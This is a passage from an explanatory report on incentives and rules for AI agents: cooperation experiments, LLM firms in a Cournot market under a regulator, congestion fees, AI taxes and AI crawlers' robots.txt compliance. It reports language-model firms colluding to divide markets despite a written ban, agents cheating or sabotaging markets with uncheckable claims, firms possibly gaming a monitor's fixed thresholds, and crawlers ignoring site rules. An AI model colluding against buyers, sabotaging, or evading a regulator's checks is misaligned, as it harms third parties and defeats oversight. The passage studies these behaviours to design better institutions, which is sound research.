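Bad influence spreads the same way. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among unmodified LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%. In an open system, the direction of the effect therefore depends on whose agent argues best and who hears the argument. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade in pairs to survive, seeds had to make up about half the population before untrained agents traded noticeably better with one another.

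Another Sugarscape experiment bears on whether agents keep their trained dispositions when instructed to act against them, which Huang and colleagues could not show with prompted agents. Two separate populations of 100 agents, one trained and one unmodified, received the same instructions to exploit others. Trades went through in 91.5% of encounters in the trained population and 21.6% in the unmodified one. But trade also kept the agents alive, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained agents would cooperate at their own principal's expense.

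Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried to influence agents by example instead of argument. In each of 108 games, ten agents chose how much of their wealth to put into a pool, which the experimenters tripled and divided equally. Each token in the pool was worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that gave it. Some groups included one or two "anchors", simple programs that gave everything every round. Without anchors, contributions started at around 55% and fell. They held roughly steady with one anchor and rose slowly with two.

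Each agent then played a single round with nine strangers and no anchors. Agents from anchored groups gave no more than the others. The model mattered far more. Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed generous, while GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a cooperative norm.

The test was unlikely to find changed values, though, because playing a game does not alter a model's weights, and each agent took only a short summary of its beliefs into the final round. The paper also reports that agents in anchored groups gave less relative to what they expected from others, and interprets this as free-riding. Part of that gap arises because two programs that give everything raise the average an agent can expect, even if the other agents behave as before.

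### Whose welfare, and measured how?

Prosocial agents can differ in whom they care about and how much. Bilò studies a general model that specifies how much each player cares about every other player. With linear congestion, the worst equilibrium can be 17/3 times as bad as the optimum even if no player cares more about another than about itself, compared with 5/2 times for selfish players. If a player does care more about another than about itself, there is no limit to how bad the worst equilibrium can be. If concern is not mutual, there may be no equilibrium in which every player makes a fixed choice rather than randomizing.

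Whom the agents care about also affects the outcome of the ten-agent game. Suppose five agents from one developer care fully about one another's principals but not about the other five principals, whose agents are loyal. The group cuts back to about 3 requests per agent, and its principals earn 49 each, half of what they earned when every agent was loyal. The other five principals earn 247 each. If their agents formed a similar group, all ten principals would earn 269 each. Agents that care only about their own group's principals can therefore hurt those principals, not only outsiders such as a cartel's buyers.

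Measuring welfare is just as difficult. Adding up earnings treats a request worth 10 to a hospital like one worth 10 to a ticket reseller. To weigh needs, an agent has to ask about them, and if prosocial agents give way to whoever needs the service most, loyal agents have a reason to exaggerate. Unlike a well-designed auction, good intentions do not remove that reason. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which is that spreading cooperation does no good if the norm is harmful.

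### Constitutions that wear away

Agents that start out prosocial may not stay that way. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms run by language-model agents, half growing barley and half growing hops. To make beer, a farm had to trade with one of the other kind. It then decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expansion. Each agent followed a short written constitution. In every round, 40 farms closed, and farms that had spent more on expansion were more likely to fill the vacancies and pass on their constitutions. The agents also revised their constitutions over time.

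One population began with a simple altruistic principle, to return at least half the beer to humans. Over 100 rounds, humans received 13.9% of the beer. A farm that gives away half its beer has half as much to expand with, so less generous versions of the constitution spread. The principle usually weakened gradually, as agents made it conditional or crowded it out with notes about which seeds grew best.

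The speed of this decline is weak evidence about real systems, because Chassang set the rates of closure and revision high so that the simulation would need less compute. The direction is more informative, because users who switch to whichever agent earns them the most would apply similar pressure.

### Cooperating only with cooperators

Prosocial agents can limit exploitation by making their cooperation conditional. In the ten-agent game, each agent could send 5.5 requests as long as everyone else does, and go back to 10 for good after any breach. A cheater gains about 613 in the round it cheats and loses 202.5 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off if at least four more rounds follow. Loyal agents can follow the same strategy out of self-interest. But if everyone knows which round is the last, loyal agents will cheat in it, and expecting this can lead them to cheat in earlier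 rounds too.

The threat to return to 10 requests is crude because it would punish the innocent along with the cheater, and a single miscounted request could trigger it. Chassang's farms could target their punishment by refusing to trade with a particular partner. A constitution that also told farms to reject partners unwilling to share raised the humans' portion to 21.6%. Requiring partners to be selective about their own partners raised it to 26.7%, but about a quarter of trades then failed, and humans received hardly any more beer.

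Strict enforcers that give away half their beer outgrow selfish farms only while selfish farms are less than a third of the population. Above that level, enforcers turn away too many partners and shrink. Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude only when enough others do. In the simulation, they applied their full trading rules only if farms had sent humans more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Humans received 33.0% of the beer, or 4,334 units compared with 2,371 from the simple altruists, even though production was 23% lower. Humans' share still declined over time.

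Conditional cooperation has its own drawbacks. Pragmatic enforcers help humans least when selfish farms are most common, which is when humans most need help. Each farm also has to read its partner's constitution, and nobody can yet be sure that a real agent acts on the principles it displays. Refusing to trade with a farm that breaks the norm is a penalty, so prosocial agents that protect themselves this way are already enforcing a rule.

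## How have language-model agents behaved under rules and under instructions to cooperate?

Selfish language-model agents respond strongly to some rules and hardly at all to others, and instructions to cooperate have had similarly mixed results. An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared enforced rules with a written instruction in the same Cournot market.

### Two firms and a regulator

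In each run, two firms, each controlled by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. Each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes for later rounds. Each firm's prompt gave it one objective, to maximise its own long-run profit.

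Firms in this position can raise prices if each leaves one product to the other. The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was 100 minus half its total supply, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, prices settle at 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800.

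Some pairs of firms played under no restrictions. Others had a notice in their prompts that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output. The remaining pairs faced a regulator, a piece of ordinary software that followed a governance graph. This is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the moves between them and the penalties attached.

One program checks the market for four warning signs: the firms changing their output in the same direction at once, their quantities staying close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on a single product. When the evidence crosses fixed thresholds, another program can change a firm's status from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A suspended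 firm produces nothing for several rounds. Firms that stop dividing the market earn credits that reduce their fines. Before each round, each firm sees a notice of its own standing, its rival's standing, and what it must do to recover.

A penalty deters a self-interested firm if p × S is at least the extra profit from colluding, where p is the chance of a penalty and S is the expected loss from it. With the figures above, colluding earns a firm an extra 356 per round. The lowest fine would take 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800, so a fine in a little over half of the rounds would cancel the gain.

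Each condition had 90 runs, split among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three pairings of these models. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels.

| | No restraint | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
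| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score for every model and pairing. The written ban had no consistent effect. Grok's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of penalties was often not enough by itself. The regulator acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) introduces POLIS, a test environment that separately records the pressure to break a rule, the forbidden proposal, the institution's intervention, the final outcome and the recovery. These separate records help distinguish rules that remove the incentive to cheat from rules that only block each attempt, which are less safe because the block has to work every time. POLIS also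 deliberately lets agents alter stored information, to test whether models will exploit this weakness.

The collusion score also has a weakness, because it depends on concentration and specialisation, which are two of the regulator's four warning signs. If both firms stopped specialising and each made 30 units of both products, prices would still be 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than from competing, yet the run would score 0. The regulator might notice how close the firms' quantities were, but that similarity doesn't affect the score. The 16% fall in profits suggests that buyers gained something from the sanctions, although fines explain part of the fall.

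### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* tests rules that need no regulator on six models told to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to contribute to a shared pot or free-ride.

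The benchmark adds one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds. A player who always cooperates with another cooperator expects 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma. One who defects at the start, and then faces defection for good, expects 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. One version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
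- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. A mediator that cooperates when both players delegate, and defects for anyone who delegates alone, makes delegating safe.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector owes a cooperator 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 1.5 instead of 3, so cooperation is the better choice.

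For mediation and contracts, the models propose the terms themselves and vote on them. The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among selfish players, though for reputation this result applies to the version with the longer record. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

Contracts helped the models most and reputation helped them least. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediation and 0.59 with repetition. With reputation it was 0.32, or 0.23 with the longer record.

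Repetition supports cooperation because players can retaliate against a partner who cheated them. When partners change, strangers have to do the punishing, and they must judge from a record whether a past defection was cheating or deserved retaliation. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most of the models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. They then defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time, so bad records spread. They were also less cooperative towards a partner who had just cooperated than towards one with no history. Cooperation fell when the models had a longer record, even though it should have helped them tell cheats from punishers.

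The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Payoffs then rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Competition favoured cooperation here because the rules had made cooperation profitable, whereas it had made Chassang's farms less generous. Before any switching, contracts divided the gains very unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.56 and GPT-4o got 0.45. A mechanism can therefore raise the total payoff while some principals get less than others whose agents negotiate better.

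### A market with cheats in it

Contracts did worse in a barter market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade for 200 rounds. Each agent made one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumed. An agent that accepted a trade could take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers added programmed cheats in stages, up to a total of 16.

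| Rule added to free communication | Total benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator adapted from the Cournot experiment | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

In *CoopEval*, agents voted once on a contract that covered the whole game, but in this market each contract needed its own proposal, review and signature. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone, and they breached 21% of the contracts that came due. Mediation took a single step, and neither side could cheat if both delegated to the mediator.

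Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. When they replaced the programmed cheats with agents prompted to sabotage the market, the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' benefit by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute the rise to extra trading opportunities, but it could also be due to chance, as could the gap between contracts and no rule, which is only half as large. The 29% lead for mediation is less likely to be due to chance. Mediation also held up fairly well against sabotage. The most damaging saboteurs, who cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, reduced the benefit by 13%. However, mediation had an advantage in the simulation because the software controlled all the goods and could guarantee delivery, which few real platforms can do.

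### A fishery without a payoff table

Agents in these games know what each outcome is worth. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues withheld that information. Their agents shared a stock of fish and had to learn from experience how fishing affected it. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, see how others were doing, and vote each round on a common rule in plain language. A run ended when the fish ran out or an agent starved.

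The researchers gave agents either a selfish starting norm, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", or an altruistic one, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and mixed the two in some groups. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic groups of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) tended to last longer. Altruistic norms did not make up for smaller models' poor understanding of the lake. Groups of smaller models soon collapsed whatever their norm when fish grew back slowly, and altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved when fish grew back quickly.

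Voting on a common rule helped groups last longer. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' success lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from others lasted under 18. Groups that began selfish and could only vote lasted 38. Letting agents write rules also has limits. In a similar commons, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that self-government raised the survival of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points under abundance but gave no such advantage under fatal scarcity.

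### Why one instruction worked and another failed

Huang and colleagues found that agents told to maximise the group's payoff reached the best joint outcome in almost every one-shot game. The written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested in a Cournot market had almost no effect. These results are compatible because Huang and colleagues replaced the agents' objective, which amounts to raising w in the ten-agent game, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues only added a ban with no penalty. They left each firm with the goal of maximising its own profit, and even restated it in the notice, which instructed firms to choose the quantities "that maximise YOUR firm's profit".

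The Cournot firms also had a harder task. Huang and colleagues' agents could see the best joint outcome in the stated payoffs, whereas a Cournot firm had to judge whether it was dividing the market or simply making more of what it produced cheaply, as competing firms also do. The ban set no threshold, but firms learned from the regulator's notices when they had gone too far. Part of the benefit of sanctions may have come from this feedback, and none of the three conditions provided it without the fines.

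An instruction to maximise the two firms' joint payoff would probably have made the Cournot market worse, because the firms in the example above earn more together when they divide the market (3,600) than when they compete (2,889). The instruction would need to include the buyers' payoff as well.

Both studies relied on prompts, so neither tested a trained disposition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call their written ban "constitutional", but distinguish it from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. They suggest fine-tuning agents on a regulator's feedback as future work, and *CoopEval* also leaves fine-tuned agents to later research.

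Differences between models give some indirect evidence that training matters. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of *CoopEval*'s four games, although its prompt told it to maximise its own points, while the newer models almost always defected. In the fast-growing fishery, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix of starting norms for 2%. But nobody trained these models to cooperate in such settings, so the differences do not show what deliberate training could achieve.

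### From games to deployed agents

In Ng and Shen's prompt, an agent has "no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate". A deployed agent is more likely to receive an ordinary task from a user who never mentions other people. Huang and colleagues' unprompted agents are closer to that case, and most of them cooperated once they had an agreement. Prompting agents to be selfish is a fair stress test for rules, which must also work on agents whose owners want to win, but it probably overstates how often agents will be selfish. Prompting them to care about the group overstates how often they will put the group first, since no principal in the experiment objects to the resulting losses.

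Penalties also work unusually smoothly in simulations. The Cournot regulator sees every unit produced, and a fine appears in the firm's prompt before its next decision. A real fine might reach the principal weeks later as an invoice, and would affect the agent only if someone changed its instructions or told it about the cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real competition.

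*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulations of government policy, warns that language models standing in for institutions can interact plausibly without reproducing what real actors did, so it scores simulations against recorded events. The experiments here partly avoid this problem because they study language models themselves, but their markets and lakes are still invented. Gupta and colleagues checked that simple programmed agents in their fishery reproduced known findings about people, such as the decline of cooperation when punishment stops. This check supports the design of the fishery more than it supports any prediction about deployed agents.

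The ranking of rules changed from one setting to another. Contracts came first in *CoopEval* but fifth of eight in the barter market, while mediation did well in both.

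## What happens if AI agents pay for the costs they impose on others?

In the Cournot experiment, the regulator had to recognise misconduct before it could fine anyone. Charging a fee on every request only requires counting the requests, because the fee applies to all users alike. The harder problems are setting the right price and deciding who gets the money.

### Deriving the fee

A fee of t per request adds t to the cost of each extra request, so a loyal agent now stops adding requests when

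110 − X − x_i − t = 0.

With ten identical agents, X = 10x_i, so each agent sends (110 − t)/11 requests. Traffic is best at 5.5 requests each, which requires t = 110 − 60.5 = 49.5.

This equals the loss that one more request causes the other nine principals, which a loyal agent would otherwise ignore.

### Who gets the money

Without a refund, each principal keeps only 30.25, so the principals would have good reason to vote for the congested service, which left them 100 each. If the service returns the 272.25 that each paid on average, everyone ends up with 302.5.

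Refunding each principal exactly what they paid would cancel the fee. Giving each principal a tenth of the revenue partly cancels it, because an agent gets back a tenth of its own payments. A fee of 49.5 then works like one of 44.55, and each agent sends 5.95 requests. The service can correct this by raising the fee to 55, or by paying each principal a ninth of what the other nine paid, so that an agent's own requests don't affect its refund.

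A service might also charge a fee to make money. If it refunds nothing, its revenue is highest at a fee of 55, when each agent sends 5 requests. At that fee, the total value is 3,000, almost the best possible, but each principal keeps only 25, so a profit-seeking operator can clear the congestion and still leave its users worse off than they were without the fee.

### Two agents for every principal

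A cap of 5.5 requests per agent avoids the question of refunds, but it is easy to evade. If every principal runs two agents, the cap allows each principal 11 requests. Loyal agents would send only 10 per principal, so traffic returns to 100 and the gain disappears. The first principal to add an agent does especially well, earning 544.5 by sending 11 requests while the others still send 5.5.

The flat fee still works because the bill depends on the number of requests, not who sends them. A principal's two agents together send 5.5 requests. Even if each agent ignores the earnings of its principal's other agent, the twenty agents send only 57.6 requests and the total is 3,018.

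Rates that rise with use bring the problem back because principals can lower their bills by splitting requests across accounts. Charging 4.5 times the square of an agent's requests gave the best traffic both on a normal day and during a fault, but a principal that divides its requests equally between two accounts halves its bill. If all ten principals do this, each sends 7.1 requests and the total falls to 2,770. If each uses ten accounts, each sends 9.2 requests and the total falls to 1,623. Free monthly allowances and refunds paid per account also reward splitting.

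Caps and rising rates therefore work only if the service knows which accounts belong to the same principal. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will congest markets but also make identity verification cheaper. Cheaper verification would make both rules more practical.

### Setting a price or setting a quantity

If the service knew everything, a fee of 49.5 and a total cap of 55 requests would have the same effect. Their effects differ when conditions change after the service has chosen its rule. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in his 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. A regulator that sets a price knows what people will pay but not how much they will use, and the reverse is true of one that sets a quantity.

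The table shows the total value when the 110 in the formula changes but the rule stays the same. The agents know about the change, and each principal keeps to its share of the cap.

| Value of the first request | Fee of 49.5 | Cap of 55 in total | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (fault) | 1,449 | 1,375 | 1,600 |
| 110 (normal day) | 3,025 | 3,025 | 3,025 |
| 130 (busy day) | 4,158 | 4,125 | 4,225 |

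Agents react too strongly to the change under the fee and not at all under the cap. The fee does slightly better here. This follows from Weitzman's rule that a price is the better choice when, as use grows, the harm from one more unit rises more slowly than the benefit to the user falls. If all ten agents increase their traffic equally, each extra request in the total raises the harm from one more request by 0.9 and lowers its benefit to the sender by 1.1.

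A cap is better than a fee when harm rises steeply with traffic. If the service crashes above 60 requests, it would crash on the busy day under the fee, because agents would send 73. The cap would hold traffic at 55.

In Weitzman's basic model, uncertainty about the harm itself does not favour either rule. Under both, agents respond to what requests are worth to them and what those requests cost, so they don't adjust to harm that nobody has told them about.

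### What drivers did

Cities have charged for congestion for decades. Stockholm ran a trial in the first seven months of 2006, with higher charges at busier times of day. Traffic across the edge of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, partly recovered when the trial ended, and fell again after the city made the charge permanent in 2007. This pattern is stronger evidence that the charge reduced traffic than a single before-and-after comparison would be, because something else is unlikely to have changed each time.

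In February 2003, London introduced a £5 daily charge for driving in a central zone. Transport for London estimated that congestion fell by about 30% at first. By 2008 congestion was back near its level before the charge, even though fewer cars were entering the zone. The agency attributed this largely to roadworks and to road space it had given to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. London also exempted minicabs until 2019, and the number entering the zone each day grew from about 4,000 to more than 18,000, partly because of ride-hailing apps.

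Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during the day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the toll, reported about 11% fewer vehicles in the first year. The revenue pays for public transport, which works somewhat like a refund, though it helps subway riders more than the drivers who pay.

### A congestion price paid by software

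Drivers are a rough guide to AI agents, which can check a price before every action. A closer comparison is Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Each new block of transactions has limited room, and wallet programs and trading bots usually work out how much to pay for a place in it.

Until 2021, users bid for room in Ethereum's blocks and paid what they had bid, a system that the Ethereum Foundation (2020) described as inefficient and needlessly costly to users. *EIP-1559* (Buterin, Conner and colleagues, 2019) proposed a base fee that is the same for every transaction in a block and adjusts to congestion, rising after a block that is fuller than a target and falling after one that is emptier. An early draft, *EIP 1559* (Buterin and Conner, 2019), limited each change to one eighth. At that rate, the fee can double in six blocks, or a little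 over a minute with one block every twelve seconds, Ethereum's pace since 2022. The new system took effect on 5 August 2021, according to Alchemy's *What is EIP-1559*.

In a 2022 study, Yulin Liu and colleagues compared Ethereum before and after the change and found that users waited less and payments within a block varied less. The change had little effect on the overall level of fees. The new system made the price easier for software to predict, but it did not create more room for transactions.

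The protocol destroys the base fee. If the computers that assemble blocks kept it, they could secretly refund part of it to favoured users and undercut the price. In the ten-agent game, destroying the revenue would leave each principal with 30.25.

With an automatic fee, the operator doesn't have to estimate harm but still has to choose a target. With a target of 55 requests, the fee would settle at 49.5 on a normal day, even if no one knew the agents' formula. During the fault, agents want to send less, so the rule would cut the fee to 19.5 and bring traffic back up to 55, although the best level is 40. The total would be 1,375, the same as under a fixed cap. An automatic fee with a fixed target is a cap enforced through a price, but unlike a cap per agent, it works however many agents a principal runs.

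### Taxes on AI

Most current proposals to tax AI are not designed to make agents pay for the costs they impose on others. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs, but none of them charges agents for the load they place on the services they call. Websites' charges for AI crawlers and stock exchanges' fees for excessive messages come closer to doing this.

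Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish taxes that discourage harm from taxes that redistribute gains or pay for oversight. Only a tax meant to discourage harm needs a Pigouvian rate. The choice of what to tax also matters. Taxing a data centre's electricity use encourages efficiency, while taxing the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. Faivre and Cen compare several possible bases:

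| What the tax applies to | What it reaches | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or paid calls to a model | Use of AI services, but not the training of the original models | Running models themselves |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and use | Building their own data centres |
| Data centres' electricity and water | All activity in the data centre, including work unrelated to AI | Moving to another state or country |

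In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process and that providers usually bill for. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar explained that using the higher of the two would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue, which would rise with unemployment. Tying the rates to unemployment makes sense for a jobs programme but has nothing to do with congestion.

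Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a similar surcharge, mainly to protect government revenue as AI replaces workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also favour taxing tokens sold to consumers. Both groups would exempt business purchases. Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing business use would add costs at every stage of production, and they compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

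That exemption is sensible for a tax meant to raise revenue, but not for one meant to reduce congestion, since a company's agent slows a shared database just as much as a consumer's agent does. Tokens are also a poor measure of load. An agent can use few tokens to write a ten-line program that sends ten thousand requests, while a more careful agent may use far more tokens working out which requests it can avoid, and would therefore pay more tax.

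Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act is closer to a Pigouvian fee because it would tax electricity use directly. It would charge data centres with a capacity above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reports Salinas's estimate that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. But the rate would be uniform, even though the same electricity use costs neighbours more where the grid is strained.

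### Tradable allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting the energy that companies use to run AI models for customers, but not to train them. Each year, a public body would give large companies free allowances, which they could use, save or sell. A company's allocation would be its volume of computing, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and by an adjustment factor. Companies that use less energy per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over.

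In the model, computing costs a company *a* per unit, and the company benefits from better performance. Without allowances, it uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units, where *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. If allowances trade at a price of *b*, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). When *k* = 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The allowance price acts as a fee because a company can't sell the allowances it uses, and the free allocation acts as a refund.

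However, the proof assumes a fixed allocation, while in the proposal the allocation grows with the company's computing. Using more this year would bring more allowances later, which weakens the reason to cut back. If a company beats the benchmark, every extra unit of computing would eventually bring it allowances to sell, so the scheme could encourage the company to use more. The scheme would also set no firm limit on the total.

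The shared service could avoid this by issuing 55 permits, 5.5 to each principal. Each permit would be worth 49.5, nobody would gain by trading, and each principal would keep 302.5. But the service would have to give the permits to principals rather than to agents, or principals would again gain by adding agents.

### When nobody can measure the harm

Faivre and Cen accept that the right rate is often unknown and suggest that a uniform rate may serve as a second-best approximation. In the ten-agent game, a fee 50% too low or 50% too high still gives a total of 2,519, three quarters of the possible gain. Rough estimates are good enough if harm grows smoothly, but not if a small error could crash the service.

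Pricing may not suit some harms. Faivre and Cen argue that taxing privacy violations or discrimination could imply that some amount of either is acceptable if paid for. A price may also make people less willing to cooperate, apart from its effect on their costs.

The taxed activity can also be hard to count. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies could under-report tokens, secretly switch to cheaper models, or use reasoning tokens that auditors cannot see. They want cloud companies to check the counts, with standard rates per type of model as a fallback and inspection of the model's internal workings as a last resort. They describe the first two methods as unsolved problems, so a token tax would currently need the third, which is the most intrusive. Companies that run models on their own hardware would escape the cloud companies' checks.

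### Many governments, and people who cannot pay

A tax on data centres can drive computing to places that do not tax it. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and would give out free allowances to prevent it. Irwin and colleagues would instead charge the tax where the customer is, so that moving the data centre would not avoid it. But the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services this way. Irwin and colleagues propose that groups of countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. Korinek and Lockwood hope that the countries leading in AI will help harmonise the rules, though these countries also have the most to lose from taxes on their own companies. A fee that a service charges for its own congestion needs no treaty, because it applies to every request wherever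 the agent runs.

A fee also gives access to whoever will pay, which may not be whoever needs it most. This problem doesn't show up in the ten-agent game because all ten principals value requests equally. Irwin and colleagues warn that a token tax could push out users who can barely afford AI now, and Faivre and Cen add that companies may pass the cost on to poorer users and smaller firms. But free access with a cap per agent also favours principals who can afford to run more agents.

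Refunds can help people who send few requests. If one principal sends only 2 requests while the other nine send 5.5 each, that principal pays 99 in fees and receives 272 from the others' payments. It would still need the money up front, unless the service deducts the refund from the bill. A government can send equal refunds because it has records of its residents, but an online service may have records only of accounts, and a refund per account would reward anyone who opened more.

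## Can websites make AI crawlers ask permission or pay?

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now use their own to gather training data, build search indexes and fetch pages while a user waits for an answer. Each visit uses the site's computing power and bandwidth, which the crawler's owner usually doesn't pay for. For three decades, websites managed this externality through a voluntary convention. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, is now turning that convention into a rule it can enforce, with an option to charge crawlers.

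### A text file that binds nobody

Martijn Koster proposed the Robots Exclusion Protocol in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, codified it in 2022 as RFC 9309. A site owner puts a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. It might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
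```

A crawler that follows the protocol downloads this file first and looks for the rules under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the rules under the asterisk. Here, OpenAI's training crawler GPTBot should fetch nothing, and all other crawlers should stay out of one folder.

The file can't enforce its own rules, so if GPTBot requests a disallowed page, the server still sends it. The server also can't verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that the protocol gives site owners no way to allow a page for search but refuse it for training, or to name a price.

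### Which crawlers comply

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested AI crawlers on websites of their own. They got results for eight of the 24 crawler names they studied. Seven obeyed robots.txt, and the exception was Bytespider, which belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

A larger test had less favourable results. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on one busy university site every two weeks. After a permissive baseline, they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most of them to stay within one section of the site, then asked most of them to stay off the site. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the limit and 26% with the ban.

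The average for the ban probably makes crawlers look worse than they are. Kim and colleagues measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file still open to it, and gave more weight to crawlers that made more requests. Obedient crawlers make few requests, so disobedient ones dominate the average. The figure for the delay probably makes crawlers look better than they are, because many already left 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to. The results for individual crawlers are more useful.

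| Crawler | Test by Liu and colleagues | Compliance with the ban in the test by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeyed | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Obeyed | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No result | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Disobeyed | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome (a browser that runs without a screen) | Not studied | 1% |

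Applebot's results conflict, possibly in part because of impostors. Kim and colleagues found that other programs sometimes use a well-known crawler's name. Slow updating could also contribute, since fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt within a week.

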